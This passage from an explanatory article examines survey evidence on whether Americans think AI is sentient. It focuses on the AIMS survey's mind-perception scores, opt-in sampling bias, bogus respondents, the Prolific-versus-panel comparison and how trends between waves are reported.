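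Anthis wrote in 2017 that he had avoided reversing many of the farming questions to prevent confusion, and that this might have been a mistake. Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) reports that the farming survey now includes the statement "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses". The AIMS statements on legal rights and a ban on sentient AI would also benefit from reversed versions.

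### How much mind do people see in AI?

Anthis and colleagues summarise their results as "high mind perception of AI", but the scores for feelings and emotions were again well below the midpoint of the 0-to-100 scale. The 2023 averages were:

| Capacity | Robots/AIs in general | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 36.8 | 32.7 |
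| Having feelings | 36.5 | 31.9 |

The team also used an established anthropomorphism scale from 0 to 10. Respondents gave the average robot 3.23 for consciousness and the average digital simulation 3.22 for emotions. The highest score was 4.04, for whether the average AI has intentions. Anthis and colleagues write that people "generally did not think" these machines had such qualities.

An average score of 36.5 for feelings could come from a public that thinks AIs have faint feelings, or from a minority that is sure they do and a majority that is sure they don't. Language models scored lower on all four capacities, just as fewer people called ChatGPT sentient, although the two columns again come from different surveys. Respondents gave language models a higher score for self-awareness (41.1) than for feelings, so they don't seem to have treated the two as the same.

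Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds figure for ChatGPT included anyone who attributed any degree of consciousness to it, a looser standard than the "yes" that AIMS required. Their sample of 300 people was also much smaller. Colombatto told the University of Waterloo that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality", which is a strong claim given that these respondents may have attributed only slight consciousness to ChatGPT.

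Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median member of the US public gave a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024, compared with 1% for the median AI researcher. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS, so the low median is compatible with many people being unsure.

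These surveys also use different concepts, and laypeople may not understand them as philosophers do. The philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery argued in 2010 that ordinary people lack the philosophical concept of subjective experience, which puts seeing red and feeling pain in the same category. Their lay participants would say that a simple robot saw red, but not that it felt pain. AIMS partly avoids this problem by defining sentience in terms of happiness and suffering. People asked about "consciousness" or "subjective experience" can more easily think of a machine that merely detects things.

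### Is seeing minds in machines a mistake?

Anthis and colleagues treat sentience and consciousness "not as facts of reality but as semantic labels" that people apply to things, which gives those things social status. On this view, someone who calls a chatbot sentient is not straightforwardly wrong. They advise designers to explain how a system works where possible, but to avoid pushing hard for or against anthropomorphism, because the tendency may be too common to remove and can be useful. A mental health chatbot might benefit from seeming human, but a self-driving car might not, because people could blame the car for a crash instead of the company that built it.

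Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that many AI researchers treat anthropomorphism mainly as a risk. The University of Waterloo's account of Colombatto and Fleming's work gives some of the reasons: most experts deny that current AI could be conscious, and people who trust it too much may become emotionally dependent on it or rely on it for critical decisions. If so, widespread belief in sentient AI is a reason to correct people, just as a common misconception about medicine would be.

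The label view is also hard to maintain consistently. Anthis and colleagues warn designers about "overattribution of experience", including attachments to systems that don't merit them, and about attributing too little. Both warnings make sense only if there is a right amount to attribute. They also say that chatbots which invent life experiences encourage "inaccurate attributions" of human characteristics. If some attributions are inaccurate, designers have little reason to leave a belief alone just because it is common. How common it is may be a good reason to correct it gently, since people who feel a machine understands them are unlikely to respond well to a lecture.

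## Can the sample and the trends be trusted?

AIMS can show whether one in five Americans or two in three hold a view. It is much weaker evidence for differences of a few percentage points, including most of the changes between waves, because its respondents come from opt-in panels. Survey researchers have criticised such panels in general, but the most detailed evidence about AIMS itself comes from the team's own comparison of two samples.

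### What "nationally representative" means here

The research company Ipsos recruited the respondents through its iSay panel and others, such as Dynata and Disqo. It set quotas for age, gender, region, race/ethnicity, education and income, so once it had enough people over 55, for example, it would stop accepting more. The team then weighted the answers by "raking", which adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample matches the census on all six.

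Weighting reduces precision because some people's answers count for more than others'. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision.

| Main wave | Respondents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
| 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |

The 2021 sample needed the most correction. For a result near 50%, all three effective sample sizes give a margin of error of about three points, matching the published margin. However, this calculation assumes random selection.

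The organisers of a probability-based panel randomly select names or addresses from a list that covers most of the population, as Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains. Raynes and Marlar (2026), of the polling company Gallup, point out that nobody knows the chance of selection in an opt-in sample, because people select themselves. Quotas can ensure that a sample has the right number of graduates, but graduates who join survey panels may still differ from those who don't. When Pew Research Center compared three samples of each type, the average error of the opt-in samples was about twice that of the probability-based samples.

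According to Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against calling opt-in samples representative and considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for them. The AIMS team has called its samples representative and reported margins of sampling error. The guidance applies to opt-in surveys in general, and many researchers ignore it. Still, Ipsos has a random-sample panel that AIMS did not use, and Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Representativeness* (2025) contrasts that panel with the "systematic biases" of nonprobability samples.

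### Careless answers and the age gap

Some people on opt-in panels click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward. In 2024, Andrew Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter of Pew Research Center explained that these "bogus respondents" inflate estimates of rare beliefs, especially among adults under 30 and Hispanic adults. In one opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. In another, 20% of that age group agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the researchers put the same question to a random-sample panel, 3% agreed.

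AIMS has a similar age pattern. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 25.6% of the youngest group believe that some current AI is sentient, compared with 10.7% of people aged 55 and over. Pew's findings might explain this gap, but nobody has shown that AIMS contains many bogus respondents.

Suppose that young people sincerely hold the belief only as often as older people, at 10.7%, and that bogus respondents raise the youngest group's figure to 25.6%. If the bogus respondents always answered yes, they would have to make up about 17% of that group. If they chose at random between yes, no and not sure, they would have to make up about two-thirds of it, which is hard to believe.

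A middle case is more realistic. If 12% of the youngest group were bogus respondents who always said yes, about 15% of the sincere respondents in that group would have said yes, and the age gap would shrink from 15 points to about five. The best-known AIMS figure would fall from 19% to about 16%, assuming the youngest group is 28% of the sample, as it was in 2024. Careless answers could therefore explain much of the age gap without changing the overall figure much.

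The team's attention check, halfway through the survey, should have removed some of these people. Two checks early in the survey might have worked better. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a study of 13,053 respondents, reports that this arrangement improved the quality of answers without making the sample less representative. However, Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that all three filtering approaches it tested slightly worsened the overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, so removing them also removes apparent Trump voters.

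One AIMS result does look like overclaiming. In 2024, 15% of the panel respondents said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, as did 32% of the separate Prolific sample. Even if some were thinking of novels, these shares seem far too high.

### The same survey on two platforms

In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues tested how much the source of respondents matters by giving the main questionnaire to 1,099 people from their usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific. For the Prolific sample, they used the platform's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, race/ethnicity and political affiliation. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items.

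| Result in 2024 | Usual panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Some current AI is sentient: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Some current AI is sentient: no | 45% | 64% |
| Some current AI is sentient: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| AI could ever be sentient: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Mind perception (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Moral concern for AIs (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
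| Perceived threat (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

Prolific respondents were more open to the possibility of sentient AI but less likely to think it already exists. They were also more likely to have talked with a robot or AI (64%, against 29% of the panel respondents). This counts against the simple view that using chatbots leads people to think chatbots are sentient, although a comparison of two samples cannot settle the question.

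The 82% figure is a poor guide to the size of the differences, because with more than 2,600 respondents a statistical test can detect quite small ones. Moral concern differed by 0.43 on a five-point scale, and the four indices with a seven-point scale differed by only 0.2 to 0.3. The gaps of six percentage points on current sentience and nine on the ban matter more to someone quoting the survey.

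The samples also contained different kinds of people. About 51% of the Prolific respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% from the panels. Only 6% had incomes of $100,000 or more, against 47%. Prolific respondents were also more liberal and less religious. The team weighted the panel data on all six census characteristics but the Prolific data only on age, sex and race/ethnicity, so the weights did not correct the Prolific sample for education or income. (The census column for education in the team's report adds up to only about 78%, so it is a poor benchmark for either sample.)

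### Why demographics do not explain the gap

An obvious response would be to adjust the Prolific results for these differences. To see whether that would work, the team used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that splits the gap between two averages into two parts:

*panel average − Prolific average = part due to measured characteristics + remainder*

To get the first part, researchers take the difference between the samples on each characteristic, multiply it by how strongly that characteristic is linked to the attitude, and add up the results. The remainder is everything the measured characteristics cannot account for.

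On mind perception, the panel respondents scored 5.0 points higher on average than the Prolific respondents. Based on the measured characteristics, the Prolific respondents should have scored about 2.2 points higher than the panel, partly because they had more exposure to AI, and people with more exposure tend to see more mind in it. The measured characteristics therefore account for −44% of the gap, which leaves about 7.2 points unexplained.

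Measured characteristics explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern and 8% of the gap in support for bans. On the other three indices, they again predicted a difference in the opposite direction. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be difficult to approximate the panel data by adjusting Prolific data for demographics.

The remainder could include people's reasons for joining a platform, how many surveys they take and how carefully they answer. The panel respondents scored higher on all six indices that the team compared, seeing AIs as more threatening and more deserving of concern. Random clicking can't explain all of this. It would pull averages towards the middle of the scale, but the panel averages for perceived threat and support for bans were further from the middle. All six differences would be consistent with a stronger tendency to agree or pick high numbers, or with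 a real difference in attitudes, and the published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Is Prolific wrong?

The title of the team's report states that Prolific data "may misestimate" attitudes, which implies that the panel results are the standard. But in a comment on the report, Pauketat declined to favour either sample and said that unknown biases could affect both. She estimated that Ipsos costs 40–50% more than Prolific and takes about twice as long.

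Her caution is justified. The panels match the census better, particularly on income, which is a good reason to prefer them for national percentages. But Prolific respondents may answer more carefully. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) found that they were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than respondents from Qualtrics, another source of survey participants. The study of nine opt-in samples similarly found that samples with demographic quotas were more representative but often produced less valid answers.

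The comparison shows that the source of respondents can change an AIMS result by six to nine points, but not which source is more accurate. Asking a random sample the AIMS questions on current sentience, legal rights and the ban would help to settle this. The survey could be short, since Pew repeated only five questions to check the Holocaust result.

The comparison between Prolific and Ipsos also helps interpret the slaughterhouse surveys, which recruited from different platforms. Support in those surveys dropped from around 40% to about 20% or less. If Prolific and Ipsos differ by about nine points on the slaughterhouse question too, the choice of platform explains only part of that drop.

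### What changed between 2021 and 2023?

Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices from the first two main waves and found nine significant changes. Among other things, people felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in it (particularly the ability to think analytically) and had more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. They also thought it more likely that sentient AI would exist within 100 years.

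Belief that sentient AI already exists did not change significantly across the three main waves. The figures differ by at most two percentage points, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to about three and a half points between two samples of this size. The spread of ChatGPT therefore had no clear effect on the best-known AIMS result.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, the later conference paper, reports significant increases in both mind perception and moral concern. This sounds more dramatic than the 2023 report but is compatible with it. The paper uses "moral concern" narrowly, for an index that averages answers about eleven kinds of AI, and small rises on many questions can produce a significant rise in the average. In the 2023 report, the team singled out only one specific kind of AI, the animal-like companion robot.

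By contrast, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 74.9% to 71.1%, and agreement that they belong in the moral circle fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. Support for legal rights barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.7%. The team treats the declines as non-significant and speculates that greater fear of AI might reduce support for protecting it. Claims that "moral concern for AI rose" should therefore specify the measure.

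When researchers run 93 tests, some will look significant by chance, so the team applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The usual version ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own cut-off. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed.) For the ninth of 93 results, the cut-off is 9/93 of the chosen rate, which is 0.0048 at a rate of 5% and 0.0097 at 10%. The conference paper used a rate of 10%, so up to about one in ten of its significant results may be false alarms.

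The increase in support for a ban narrowly missed even the 10% threshold for significance, at 0.1005. The 2023 report also treats it as non-significant. The Sentience Institute press release nevertheless lists support for banning "sentience-related AI technologies" among the significant increases, so it is the wrong source to cite for that trend.

### Did people start to expect sentient AI sooner?

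The team's publications disagree about the change in the expected arrival of sentient AI.

| Source | Median in 2021 | Median in 2023 | Was the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 report | 10 years | 5 years | No |
| Sentience Institute, press release | Not given | 5 years | Yes |
| *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* | 5 years | 5 years | Yes (p < 0.001), with a caution |

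The 2023 report also states that expectations shortened "by 3 years", although the two medians it gives are five years apart. The answers themselves may cause part of the confusion. If many people type round numbers such as 5, 10 or 20, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one of these to the next. A change in the whole distribution can also be significant while the median stays the same. Neither effect explains why two publications give different medians for the same 2021 data.

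The swapped answer codes are another problem. Anyone who typed 0 in 2021 to mean "now" was excluded from the median instead of being counted as zero years. Such mistakes would make the 2021 median too high, so the expected dates would appear to move earlier in 2023.

The question about the likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years avoids this problem, and the increase there was significant in the 2023 report. That increase is better evidence that people came to see sentient AI as more likely, though it does not show that they expected it to arrive five years sooner.

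### Why is support for a ban both 62% and 69%?

The 61.5% figure comes from the main 2023 survey and the 69.5% figure from the Supplement, in which different people answered the same question. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Supplement's extra questions about the dangers of AI may explain it.

Each number is correct for its own survey, but only the main survey is suitable for tracking change. Its figures are 57.7% in 2021, 61.5% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Using the Supplement's figure for 2023 would produce a 12-point jump followed by a fall, neither of which appears in the main series.

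The rise of about eight points from 2021 to 2024 is probably too large to be sampling error. It is about three and a half times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the effective sample sizes that assumes about a sixth of each sample had no opinion. But the rise is no larger than the nine-point gap between the panels and Prolific in the same two months of 2024, and part of it could come from a change in the mix of people on the panels since 2021. There is some reason for concern about the 2021 wave in particular, because its sample needed more weighting than the later ones and the team adjusted its sampling during data collection. This is an inference from the published figures, but the team also advises readers to interpret the trends "with caution".

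### Corrections, open data and the 2025 wave

The team preregistered each wave, publicly recording its plans in advance. For the 2021 wave, it registered its hypotheses, predictions and methods in October, then submitted an update in December to cover the sampling adjustment. The archive approved the update in January 2022, just after data collection ended, as Pauketat and colleagues disclose in a footnote. Preregistration makes it harder to invent a prediction after seeing the results, but the press release still described the changes more strongly than the report did.

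The team has also corrected the 2021 report, which originally gave 2019 as the year of the census estimates used for the weights. The revised version of September 2023 gives 2017. The correction probably matters little for the percentages, because the make-up of the adult population changes slowly.

Open data is the most useful of these measures. Pauketat and colleagues have published the raw data and code for the first wave and the 2023 surveys. A researcher could use them to apply the same test and threshold to every change between waves, or to check whether belief in current sentience is concentrated among people who give contradictory answers. Since Pew found the most bogus answers among young and Hispanic respondents, an unusually high rate of that belief in both groups would be a warning sign.

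The Sentience Institute does not appear to have published results from the 2025 wave or its supplement yet. The 2024 results took about fourteen months to come out, so a delay is not unusual. The newest published AIMS figures are for Americans' views at the end of 2024.
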